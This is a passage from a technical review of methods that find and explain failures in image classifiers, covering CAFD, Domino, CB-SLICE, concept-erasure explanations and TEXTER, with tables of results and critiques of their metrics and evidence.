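The weights β are fitted on the classifier's own training images, since their true labels show which predictions were wrong. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also tried random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, and chose logistic regression because it performed well and runs fast. On ImageNet the model has over 2,000 features, ten of which come from concepts.

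### What CAFD counts as a fault

CAFD is meant for an engineer who has many unlabelled pictures and can label only a few. It ranks the pictures, and the engineer labels those at the top of the list. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count faults instead of failures, because finding 100 different problems is more useful to the engineer than finding 100 failures with the same cause.

To do this, they use a method from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021). An older network, VGG-16, computes features for all misclassified pictures. The method then reduces the number of dimensions, groups pictures that lie close together, and counts each cluster as one fault. The 2021 paper describes this as an approximation, and it is a loose one, because VGG-16's features describe what the pictures look like rather than why the classifier misclassified them. The classifier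 may get two pictures of trucks in snow wrong for different reasons, and one badly set weight may cause failures in many clusters.

CAFD outputs a ranked list of images, so it doesn't locate failures inside the network or show whether the encoder or the head needs repair. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues acknowledge that their goal differs from that of Hu and colleagues. For that reason, CAFD can't replace heatmaps for debugging, even if it is better at finding failures.

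Their measure is the fault detection rate (FDR):

FDR = distinct faults found / min(pictures labelled, total faults)

The denominator is the most faults anyone could find with that many labels. By this method, the classifiers have 319 faults on CIFAR-10, 690 on CIFAR-100 and 5,801 on ImageNet.

### Results against five baselines

Three of the baselines use only the classifier's probabilities: DeepGini, Vanilla Softmax (which ranks images by MSP) and Margin (which uses the gap between the two highest probabilities). DATIS compares how strongly the nearest training images support the predicted class and the best alternative. RTS combines uncertainty with a preference for varied images. The table shows half of the results. Its last column uses the CAFD paper's formula for improvement.

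| Dataset | Pictures labelled | CAFD | Best baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (1%) | 0.75 | 0.68 (DATIS) | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (5%) | 0.73 | 0.71 (DATIS) | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (10%) | 0.96 | 0.92 (DATIS) | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 (1%) | 0.78 | 0.68 (DeepGini, DATIS) | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 (5%) | 0.58 | 0.56 (DeepGini) | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 (10%) | 0.71 | 0.63 (DeepGini, Vanilla) | 22% |
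| ImageNet | 500 (1%) | 0.81 | 0.76 (DeepGini) | 21% |
| ImageNet | 2,500 (5%) | 0.69 | 0.63 (DeepGini) | 16% |
| ImageNet | 5,000 (10%) | 0.60 | 0.53 (DeepGini) | 15% |

The "21% improvement" on ImageNet is easy to misread. It comes from dividing the difference by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score:

(0.81 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 21%

Labelling the 500 images that CAFD ranks highest reveals about 405 faults, compared with about 380 for DeepGini's top 500, an increase of 25, or 6.6%. The formula also produces large percentages when a baseline is nearly perfect, as in the third row, where a difference of 0.04 becomes 50%. Over all 18 combinations of dataset and budget, the headline improvement is 18.3%, while the average difference in FDR is slightly less than 0.05.

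CAFD beat every baseline in all 18 combinations, and no single baseline always came second. This is good evidence that CAFD works, but weaker than 18 separate wins would be, because each budget includes the pictures from the smaller budgets. There are effectively three separate comparisons, one per classifier.

These results also put a lower bound on each method's precision at detecting failures. Every new fault requires at least one misclassified picture, so at least 405 of CAFD's top 500 pictures on ImageNet must be failures, a precision of at least 81%. But the same argument gives at least 76% for DeepGini, which uses only the classifier's probabilities. As with ORCA, it is hard to improve much on the simple baseline.

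### Run time and the map

CAFD takes about 840 seconds (14 minutes) to rank ImageNet's 50,000 test images, or 17 milliseconds per image. DeepGini takes 105 seconds, DATIS 1,321 and RTS 104,400 (29 hours). CAFD's time excludes the one-time work of building the vocabulary and training the model. Fourteen minutes is acceptable for choosing images to label, which happens rarely.

The map has an R² of 0.83 for the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 0.82 for a ResNet152 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for the ResNet101 on ImageNet. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that it preserves enough meaning for the concepts to be reliable. R² can't establish this, because many of the vocabulary's 72,582 concepts will have almost the same similarity to a picture, so a small error in the embedding can replace several of the top ten. One could easily check how many of the ten stay the same when CLIP processes the picture directly.

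The map may also be unnecessary here. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* reports that running CLIP on all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures takes 36 seconds, about a third of the time ResNet101 takes. Running CLIP directly would add roughly 4% to CAFD's 840 seconds and remove the map's errors. For the much smaller ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CLIP takes 4 seconds and the classifier 3.5, so running both would about double the time. Hu and colleagues' reason for not running CLIP after deployment was the computation it requires. These measurements come from a server with a large graphics card, but they suggest that the strength of that reason depends heavily on the classifier and the hardware.

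### Does the ratio itself help?

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues write that the ratios provide information the other features lack, but they publish no results for CAFD without the ratios. Their evidence is that the ratios and the neighbour score have the largest weights in the logistic regression, and that two related measures also show them to be the most influential.

None of the baselines isolates the contribution of the ten ratios. DeepGini uses only probabilities and DATIS relies mainly on neighbours, whereas CAFD combines both and learns how to weight them from thousands of labelled examples. This difference could explain CAFD's whole advantage. The obvious control is the same logistic regression without the ten ratios, which would take a few minutes to train.

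The size of the weights is weak evidence for another reason. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compute the ratios from the same training images they use to fit the logistic regression. If a concept occurs in only one training image, its ratio is 1 when the classifier mislabelled that image and 0 when it didn't, so the ratio reveals the outcome the regression is meant to predict. Many concepts are probably this rare, since 13% of those in the CIFAR-10 test set don't occur in the training set at all. The regression would then rely too heavily on the ratios and give them inflated weights. This leak can't explain CAFD's results on test images, where it doesn't exist, and may even have made them worse. Excluding each training image when computing its own ratios would fix the problem.

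A related problem arises when a classifier makes few errors on its training images, as networks trained on CIFAR-10 often do. If ResNet18 labels 99.9% of them correctly, there are only 50 failures. Each has ten concepts, so at most 500 of the 18,510 concepts can have a ratio above zero, and a typical new picture would get a vector of ten zeros. These failures may also be unusual, such as mislabelled pictures, and so a poor guide to failures on new pictures. With no training failures, the logistic regression could not be trained.

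Abbasishahkoo and colleagues don't report how many training images their classifiers got wrong. ImageNet is probably less affected, because networks of this size usually misclassify a substantial share of its 1.28 million training images. CAFD's average advantage over the best baseline is largest on ImageNet (0.06) and smallest on CIFAR-10 (0.03), but three datasets are too few to show that this is the reason. Computing the ratios from labelled images that weren't used to train the classifier would solve both problems, but someone would have to label them.

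### Using the same concepts to measure diversity

The earlier paper uses the Visual Genome concepts to choose varied pictures for retraining. Its measure, Concept-Based Diversity (CBD), is the entropy of the concepts in a set of pictures:

CBD = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of all concept mentions that belong to concept c. If two pictures both have the concepts "truck" and "road", each concept has a share of 0.5 and CBD is 1. If one has "truck" and "road" and the other "frog" and "leaf", there are four shares of 0.25 and CBD is 2.

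The method ranks pictures by how uncertain the classifier is about them, selects enough from the top to fill a tenth of the budget, then goes down the rest of the list and adds a picture only if it raises CBD. On ImageNet, fine-tuning on the selected pictures achieved on average 38% of the accuracy gain that labelling every candidate would have brought, compared with an average of 33% for the best baseline at each budget.

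Unlike the CAFD paper, this one tests the parts of its method separately. Uncertainty alone achieved about 16% of the possible gain, and so did a version that started from random pictures instead of uncertain ones, so the combination clearly helps. The concepts may not need names, though, because any measure that recognises similar pictures might work as well. CBD agrees closely with an older measure that uses only image features (rank correlations are at least 0.90 when CLIP supplies the concepts), and its main advantage over that measure is speed.

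CBD probably also tolerates noisy concepts better than CAFD does. It only needs to give similar pictures similar concepts, even if they are wrong, whereas CAFD has to name the right concepts to explain a failure.

### Finding groups of failures and describing them

Other methods start from the failures, group related ones into "error slices", and then look for words that describe each slice. For example, a bird classifier's failures on land birds photographed over water form an error slice. These methods need no heatmap, and they can use a large vocabulary because they compare each description with a whole slice instead of estimating every pair of concepts.

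*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) embeds labelled pictures with CLIP or a similar model. It then fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions, so pictures in a cluster tend to look alike and to be misclassified in the same way. Finally, it searches for text whose embedding matches the cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had created with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a misleading correlation and some had many wrong labels. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of cases.

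Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a simpler model. For each class, they train a linear classifier in CLIP's space to separate the pictures that the original network gets right from those it gets wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary points from easy pictures to hard ones. To describe this direction in words, they compare it with (c − r)/‖c − r‖, where r is the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and c is the embedding of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". Subtracting r isolates what the extra words add and cancels the offset that all text embeddings share.

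Fitting a direction for each class would be a compact replacement for heatmaps on ImageNet. A direction and a constant take 513 numbers per class, regardless of how many captions are compared with them, so all 1,000 classes need about half a million numbers. Accuracy on held-out pictures also shows whether a class has a consistent pattern of failure, which the heatmaps can't show. The shortage of failures remains a problem, since 12 per class are very few for fitting a direction in 512 dimensions.

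Jain and colleagues tested the method on networks with a known weakness, which they created by removing most pictures of one subclass from each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method ranked the caption for the reduced subclass first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. It had only five subclasses to choose from, which is much easier than choosing from all of Visual Genome.

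They also had a shortage of failures. A ResNet18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 was 93% accurate, and they considered its errors too few to study, so their main experiment used a weaker network trained on a fifth of the data. They found the failures on pictures held out from training. They advise against using the network's own embeddings if the network fits its training data perfectly, because it may have memorised unusual pictures. The same warning applies to CAFD, whose ratios come from training images.

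A drawback of using CLIP's own embeddings is that Domino and the directions of Jain and colleagues describe what the misclassified pictures have in common, not how the classifier represents them. Hu and colleagues start from the classifier's embeddings, which at least makes it possible to notice that information is missing. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the earlier methods' explanations come from a separate model and may be inaccurate or biased.

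CB-SLICE avoids this by examining a concept bottleneck model, whose own concept scores determine the label. It selects the concepts that most affect the predictions on misclassified pictures, then groups the failures by their predicted and true values for these concepts. If the predicted concepts are wrong, the fault lies in the part that recognises concepts. If they are all correct, the fault lies in the step from concepts to label, usually because that combination of concepts is rare in the training data. This distinction is similar to the one between encoder errors and head errors, but it needs no map or reference model.

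One of the groups CB-SLICE found consists of land birds that the model labelled as water birds. The model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the birds with this attribute in the dataset are water birds. A water background alone would explain these errors poorly, because the model correctly classifies about 80% of land birds shown against water.

The next table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on four datasets with known slices. It shows what share of the ten most typical pictures in the best-matching group belong to the known slice. The models tested are concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together.

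| Dataset | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE, because its list of concepts includes the attributes that define the known slices, such as the background or the colour red. The list may not include the right concept for an unexpected problem. CB-SLICE also can't examine an existing ResNet directly. It requires training a concept bottleneck model, usually with concept labels for every picture, and the reason for using CLIP was to avoid such labels. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that missing or wrong concept labels would probably make the method less effective.

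*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen et al., 2023) uses sentences instead of pictures to look for failures in classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. Because the gap between CLIP's image and text clusters is roughly constant and at right angles to the directions in which embeddings vary, a classifier trained on image embeddings usually gives similar answers for text embeddings. One can therefore test it on sentences such as "a photo of a gull in a forest", covering hundreds of combinations of species and places, and see which it gets wrong. This can reveal problems that no test picture shows. But an ordinary ResNet18 can't take CLIP embeddings as input, so this method would need a map in the opposite direction, from CLIP's space to ResNet18's features.

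More recent work leaves the description to a generative model, so nobody has to choose a vocabulary. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) embed test pictures with a successor to CLIP, subtract each class's average embedding so that the surroundings count for more than the object, and cluster the resulting embeddings. GPT-5 mini then lists five features shared by ten pictures from each cluster. On photographs of dogs, the method found artificial disturbances that Alblas and colleagues had added. On military vehicles, the clusters mostly reflected the surroundings and their descriptions overlapped. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the results don't yet justify full automation. The military test also used the same model as both the classifier under test and the source of the embeddings, so anything the model couldn't recognise was likely to be missing from the clusters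 too.

A fluent description can also fit ten pictures by coincidence. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for networks that detect and outline objects, checks for this. It uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, a VLM to find the objects to which each reason applies, and a statistical test to determine whether errors are more common among those objects. The same check could be applied to the eight misclassified trucks from Hu and colleagues. If the proposed reason is that the wheels are hard to see, one could collect a few hundred new pictures of trucks with hidden wheels and count how many ResNet18 gets wrong.

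## Removing concepts to test whether they caused an error

One way to find out whether a concept caused an error is to take it out of the classifier's embedding and see whether the label changes. Canizales, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Mangal published such a test in May 2026, in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. It has four steps for each picture:

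1. The map carries the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space.
2. An erasure method removes one or more concepts from it.
3. A second affine map, fitted by regression in the opposite direction, carries the result back.
4. The classifier's head labels the altered embedding.

Removing a concept from an image means setting the similarity between the concept's vector and the image's embedding to zero. Because of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, the embeddings and concept vectors are centred first, so zero is roughly the average similarity and values can be negative. For example, a picture of a car might have a negative similarity to "flight", written as flight(−) in the paper. Removing "flight" from that picture raises the similarity to roughly the average.

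### Two kinds of explanation

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that suffices for the prediction, so the label stays the same whichever other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose removal changes the label. A set is minimal if every concept in it is needed, so one picture can have many explanations of different sizes.

In an invented example, a classifier with two classes and three concepts labels a truck "car". Its score for "car" minus its score for "truck" is a constant of −2.5, plus 3 for "low roof", 2 for "road" and 1 for "shiny", which totals 3.5.

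| Concepts kept | Lead of "car" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.5 | truck |
| low roof | 0.5 | car |
| road | −0.5 | truck |
| shiny | −1.5 | truck |
| low roof, road | 2.5 | car |
| low roof, shiny | 1.5 | car |
| road, shiny | 0.5 | car |
| all three | 3.5 | car |

The abductive explanations are {low roof} and {road, shiny}, since either set is enough for the classifier to predict "car". The contrastive explanations are {low roof, road} and {low roof, shiny}. Removing any one concept doesn't change the prediction, so testing only single concepts would wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

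Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. If they shared none, one could keep the first set and remove the second, and the label would have to both stay the same and change. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this fact to find new explanations from old ones.

### Three ways to remove a concept

Canizales and colleagues propose a method called orthogonal erasure, or Ortho. Let z be the embedding in CLIP's space and let the columns of C be the concept vectors. The target t contains 0 for each concept to remove and the current dot product with z for each of the others. The closest embedding to z that meets these targets is

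r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t), where G = CᵀC

and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which is the ordinary inverse if no concept vector is a combination of the others. With a single concept c of length one, this reduces to r = z − (c·z)c.

Suppose that an image has the embedding z = (0.8, 0.6), "taxi" is (1, 0) and "van" is (0.6, 0.8), so z's dot products with them are 0.80 and 0.96. Subtracting z's component along "taxi" gives (0, 0.6), which also halves the dot product with "van". Ortho has to keep that dot product at 0.96, so it doubles the second coordinate and returns (0, 1.2). If two concept vectors have a cosine of ρ, removing one while keeping the dot product with the other fixed changes the embedding by 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as much as subtraction alone, which is 2.3 times for ρ = 0.9. Ortho then removes only the part of "taxi" that "van" doesn't share, and the head may receive an embedding unlike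 that of any real picture.

The other two methods are older. SpLiCE, from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), rewrites the embedding as a mixture of a few concept vectors, then adds them up without the unwanted one. *LEACE* (2023) uses labelled examples to fit an affine function that stops any linear classifier from detecting the concept while changing the embeddings as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for each yes-or-no concept. It isn't clear where the labels for words like "taxi" came from, since RIVAL10 has labels for only 18 attributes.

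### The monotonicity assumption

Checking exactly whether ten concepts out of 300 form an abductive explanation would take far too long, because it means trying all 2²⁹⁰ ways of removing the others. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the kept concepts give the original label, restoring another concept never changes it. The head then has to run only once, with every concept outside the set removed, because that is the hardest case.

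The assumption holds in the example above because all three concepts favour "car". It fails if we add a fourth, "cargo area", which lowers the lead of "car" by 1. Keeping only "low roof" still gives "car", with a lead of 0.5, but restoring "cargo area" changes the label to "truck". So {low roof} passes the quick check but isn't sufficient. This is likely with misclassified trucks, because a picture of a truck usually contains some evidence for "truck".

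To test the assumption, the researchers took up to 50 common explanations for each group of pictures, restored ten random concepts one at a time and checked the label after each. The label stayed the same in 72% of checks for correctly labelled cars, 65% for misclassified trucks and 99% for lakes labelled as pasture, but only 53% for rivers labelled as crops. They conclude that the property holds in the great majority of cases, which overstates the result for rivers. For trucks, a "sufficient" set usually preserves the label, but not always.

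They also prove that the minimal contrastive explanations are the same with or without the monotonicity assumption. However, two of the three algorithms shrink a set by deleting one concept at a time, so without monotonicity they can stop too early and miss a smaller set inside the one they return. The removals they report still change the label.

With Ortho, the assumption may not even be necessary. If the map back and the head are both linear (apart from constants), removing concept i lowers the predicted class's lead over a given rival by a fixed amount aᵢ, whichever other concepts are gone. The worst case for a set is to remove every outside concept that helps the prediction and keep every one that hurts it:

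lowest lead = original lead − Σ max(0, aᵢ)

where the sum runs over the concepts outside the set. For {low roof} in the example with "cargo area", this is 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5, so the set correctly fails. Ten classes need only nine such sums. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, use essentially this calculation to guarantee sufficient and minimal sets for a linear last layer with bounded features, but their "concepts" are single neurons without names. Combining the two methods should give exact guarantees for named concepts, provided that nothing rescales the embedding after the removal.

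### Models, vocabularies and missing explanations

Canizales and colleagues studied five classifiers. EuroSAT is the dataset of satellite images used to test ORCA. VGG19 is an older convolutional network whose head receives 4,096 features.

| Classifier | First trained on | Head trained on | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | LAION400M | none | 150 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | RIVAL10 | 300 |
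| ResNet18 | satellite pictures | EuroSAT | 300 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | RIVAL10 | 200 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | EuroSAT | 200 |

The concepts come from about 13,000 frequent words in picture captions. Filtering out function words, near-duplicates and words too similar to the class names leaves 1,500. The list for each classifier contains the words with the highest average similarity in absolute value, and is long enough that removing all of them changes the label of most pictures. For CLIP, removing 150 words chosen this way changed the label of at least 75% of pictures with every erasure method, while a list ordered by word frequency needed 650 words.

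These vocabularies are much smaller than the fixed ones built for ImageNet, because n concepts form 2ⁿ sets. With 300 concepts, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets, too many to search exhaustively. One algorithm therefore checks only the 45,150 sets of one or two concepts, and another stops after 250 rounds. A third takes the explanations found for one picture and tries them on the others. Each run had a limit of ten hours.

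LEACE needs a new calculation for every combination of concepts. It produced abductive explanations for only one of 12 groups of pictures, and for about 2% of the pictures in that group. SpLiCE produced nothing for VGG19 because rewriting the embedding often changed the label before the researchers had removed any concepts, so they dropped it for those models. They also left out every picture whose label stayed the same after they removed the whole vocabulary, so the percentages below exclude the pictures that the method can't explain at all.

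### Misclassified trucks

For trucks that ResNet18 gets wrong, these were the most common contrastive explanations:

| Erasure method | Removal that changes the label (share of pictures) |
|---|---|
| Ortho | taxi (55%); whip (48%); civic and flight(−) together (33%) |
| SpLiCE | van (65%); civic (38%); wagon (30%); driver (23%) |
| LEACE | civic (75%); taxi (70%); van (65%); golf (58%) |

Keeping "taxi" alone was enough to preserve the wrong label in 63% of pictures with Ortho.

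ResNet18 probably mistakes many of these trucks for cars. "Civic" and "golf" make sense if CLIP associates them with the Honda and the Volkswagen, and "whip" is American slang for a car. If so, an engineer who already knows that a truck was labelled "car" learns little from being told that its embedding resembles a taxi, because that nearly repeats the wrong label.

Canizales and colleagues present such removals as possible repairs. However, a contrastive explanation only requires the label to change, so removing "taxi" would count even if it changed "car" to "ship" and the image was still misclassified. They don't report how often the label changed to "truck", the correct one.

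The result also depends heavily on the erasure method. Removing "civic" alone changed the label in 75% of pictures with LEACE and 38% with SpLiCE. With Ortho, "civic" isn't among the top three concepts, so its figure is at most 33%. Sampling error can't explain these differences, since all three methods used the same pictures. There were apparently only about 40 pictures (every percentage fits a multiple of 1/40), so each figure is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure is about 59% to 87%.

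The truck heatmaps had pointed to "wheels", but "wheel" isn't among the top explanations for the trucks here, even though it is in the vocabulary (it appears in a common explanation for correctly labelled cars). The heatmaps could still be right. Wheels fit a car as well as a truck, so removing the concept may not favour either label. And if the encoder failed to detect a truck's wheels, the test can only raise "wheel" to its average level, which may be far below its level in an ordinary truck.

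### Lakes labelled as pasture

With Ortho, removing "sea" changed the label of every lake that VGG19 had called pasture in satellite pictures. This result is less impressive than it looks, because "sea" ought to be evidence for a lake. Removing it should make "pasture" more likely, if it does anything.

Other single removals worked nearly as well, including "fog" (98%) and "mosquito" (97%). LEACE reached 100% with "smoke", "comet", "dust", "ocean" and "sea". Keeping "fog", "smoke", "comet" and "duck" together was enough to preserve the wrong label in 96% of pictures. The search that shares explanations between pictures found more than 10,000 sufficient sets per picture.

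The label more likely changes because these pictures lie close to a class boundary, or because erasure damages the embedding, than because VGG19 bases its decision on mosquitoes. A simple control would be to remove random directions from the same embeddings, moving each embedding the same distance, and count how often the label changes. If it changed almost every time, a label change after removing a named concept would not show that the concept caused the error.

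As a related check, the researchers mixed pictures from several groups and found that each explanation then covered a much smaller share of the pictures, so the explanations don't apply equally to everything. This check is useful, but it can't rule out that one group consists of fragile predictions.

The same VGG19's correct predictions also had strange explanations. For correctly labelled crops, "modest" was sufficient in 96% of pictures, "memorial" in 90% and "jacket" in 88%. Removing words that don't describe anything visible in satellite images from the vocabulary would at least make such results easier to judge.

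### Do the explanations carry over to other pictures?

To measure this, Canizales and colleagues randomly split each group of pictures in half and listed the most common explanations for each half. They then compared the two lists by IoU, as the heatmap detector does with heatmaps. For example, two lists of five explanations that have three in common have an IoU of 3/7, or 0.43.

The paper reports its results in bar charts without exact figures, for lists of one to five explanations. The most common explanations stayed stable in most cases, about equally for right and wrong predictions, though some combinations of methods had no overlap. Longer explanations scored worse, partly because two sets that differ in one concept count as completely different.

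The most common explanations are therefore probably not accidents of the sample. But if removing "taxi" changes the label of over half the trucks, "taxi" will be near the top of the list for almost any half of the pictures. A consistent flaw in the map or in the erasure method would pass this test too. The second half also contains only pictures already known to have the same true label and the same kind of prediction, so the test doesn't show that an explanation can predict new errors.

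A few explanations also cover most of each group. In the four groups the paper examines most closely, at least one erasure method could account for every picture with five explanations or fewer. An engineer would have a short list to read, although the algorithm chose it from hundreds or thousands of candidates specifically to cover those pictures.

### Does the concept really disappear?

Erasing a concept guarantees that an embedding has zero similarity to it in CLIP's space, but the classifier's head works in the classifier's own space. To measure how much of a concept remains after the embedding is mapped back, the researchers trained linear detectors for individual concepts on the classifier's embeddings. In one example with pictures of wheels, the detector's score for "wheels" was 0.92 before any removal. It was still 0.79 after "wheels" was removed and the embedding was mapped back,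 compared with 0.84 when "ears" was removed instead.

Removing the wheel concept lowered the detector's score by only 0.06 more than removing an irrelevant concept did. The researchers count such a check as passed if the score falls at all. The detector may partly respond to vehicles in general, in which case the drop in score understates how much of the wheels disappeared, but the result is still weak evidence that erasure works as intended.

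For VGG19, much of the drop in score comes from mapping the embedding to CLIP's space and back. This mapping alone cut one detector's score from 0.99 to 0.44, which is another reason to distrust the explanations for the lakes. One could reduce the problem by mapping back only the difference that erasure makes and adding it to the classifier's original embedding, so that an embedding with nothing removed would stay exactly the same.

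Canizales and colleagues also removed concepts from the pictures themselves. They took contrastive explanations such as {sea, freight} for ships and used an image generator to replace the corresponding parts with a white background, dirt or grass. If the explanations were correct, the labels should have changed, but 96% of the edited pictures kept their original label.

The edited pictures' embeddings still had positive similarities to the removed concepts. The researchers conclude that encoders infer concepts from context, so they still associate a ship on grass with the sea. This is plausible and resembles CLIP's concept hallucination. It also means that {sea, freight} describes a direction in the embedding that the head depends on, but is of little help to an engineer predicting which pictures will cause errors.

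The main limit of removing concepts as a debugging method is that it doesn't show why the encoder detected them. Changing the head's input and observing the result is more informative than a heatmap, which shows only that certain concepts and errors occur together. But everything before that input stays fixed. If removing "taxi" corrects a truck's label, the encoder may have misread the truck's shape, or there may be a real taxi beside the truck. Errors that arise in the encoder therefore need further investigation.

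### TEXTER: starting from the features behind the decision

Yamauchi and colleagues, whose "cushions" example showed the weakness of choosing descriptions by similarity, propose a different remedy called TEXTER. It finds the features that contributed most to the prediction before looking for words to describe them. They introduced the method in December 2025 and later published it in the Findings of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

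TEXTER works as follows:

1. It computes how much each feature contributed to the predicted class's score. For a linear head, this is the feature's value multiplied by its weight.
2. It takes the six features with the largest contributions and generates an artificial picture, called a concept image, that activates them strongly.
3. It passes patches of the concept image through the classifier's encoder and the map into CLIP's space.
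4. It compares them with 130 candidate descriptions and returns the most similar ones.

The full version of TEXTER first passes the embedding through a sparse autoencoder, which makes a large difference for vision transformers. A standard vision transformer gave 99% of concept images the same label as the original pictures with the autoencoder, but only 11% without it. For ResNet-18, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 92% to 80%.

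Each picture gets a new list of candidate concepts. GPT-3.5 writes 100 short descriptions from the name of the predicted class, and Qwen2.5-VL, which is also given the picture, adds 30. This avoids both the large fixed vocabularies and words like "modest". But both models are asked for features that fit the predicted class, so almost any choice from the list will sound reasonable, even when the prediction is wrong.

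In one example, combining the candidates for two classes partly solves this problem. A classifier had labelled a water snake "stick insect". TEXTER returned descriptions such as "slender antennae" for "stick insect" and "slithering through vegetation" for "water snake". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for insect limbs. This hypothesis is more useful than "taxi", and an engineer could test it by editing the fragments out of the image.

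However, the original picture affects the concept image only by determining which six features are used. If a misclassified truck activates the same six features as an ordinary car, their concept images will be much the same. TEXTER will then describe the features the classifier generally uses to recognise cars, without showing what in this truck activated them.

### How faithful are TEXTER's descriptions?

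The main evaluation measures how well the descriptions match TEXTER's own concept images. TEXTER scores highest for every model, but it selects its descriptions for that match, so the result is weak evidence about the classifier's reasons. When the descriptions are compared with the original images instead, the older method of Moayeri and colleagues scores highest. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't test whether a description reflects the cause of the decision.

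A second test comes closer to removing concepts. For each description, a segmentation model marks the matching region of the picture. The test then adds the marked regions step by step to a blank image, or deletes them from the original, and tracks the score of the predicted class. A good description should give a high average score for insertion and a low one for deletion. The pictures come from PASCAL VOC and often show several objects. "Whole embedding" is the method of Moayeri and colleagues. The DINO encoders were trained without labels.

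| Encoder | Random description | Whole embedding | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 / 0.278 | 0.476 / 0.274 | 0.508 / 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 / 0.300 | 0.481 / 0.308 | 0.490 / 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 / 0.338 | 0.498 / 0.338 | 0.549 / 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 / 0.292 | 0.390 / 0.292 | 0.405 / 0.270 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 / 0.319 | 0.447 / 0.328 | 0.470 / 0.293 |

Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score. TEXTER does best in all ten comparisons, but the margins are often small and have no confidence intervals. Choosing descriptions by their similarity to the whole embedding does no better overall than choosing them at random, which weakens the case for methods that use this similarity to explain a decision.

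But TEXTER could outperform other methods on this test just by describing the right object. In a picture of a person in a car, "hair" marks the person and "dashboard" marks the car, so "hair" will do better for the prediction "person" whatever the classifier used. Similarly, Yamauchi and colleagues mention that "cat body" and "striped pattern" mark nearly the same region, so the test can hardly distinguish them. Running the test with only the class name as the description would show how much of TEXTER's advantage comes from finding the object.
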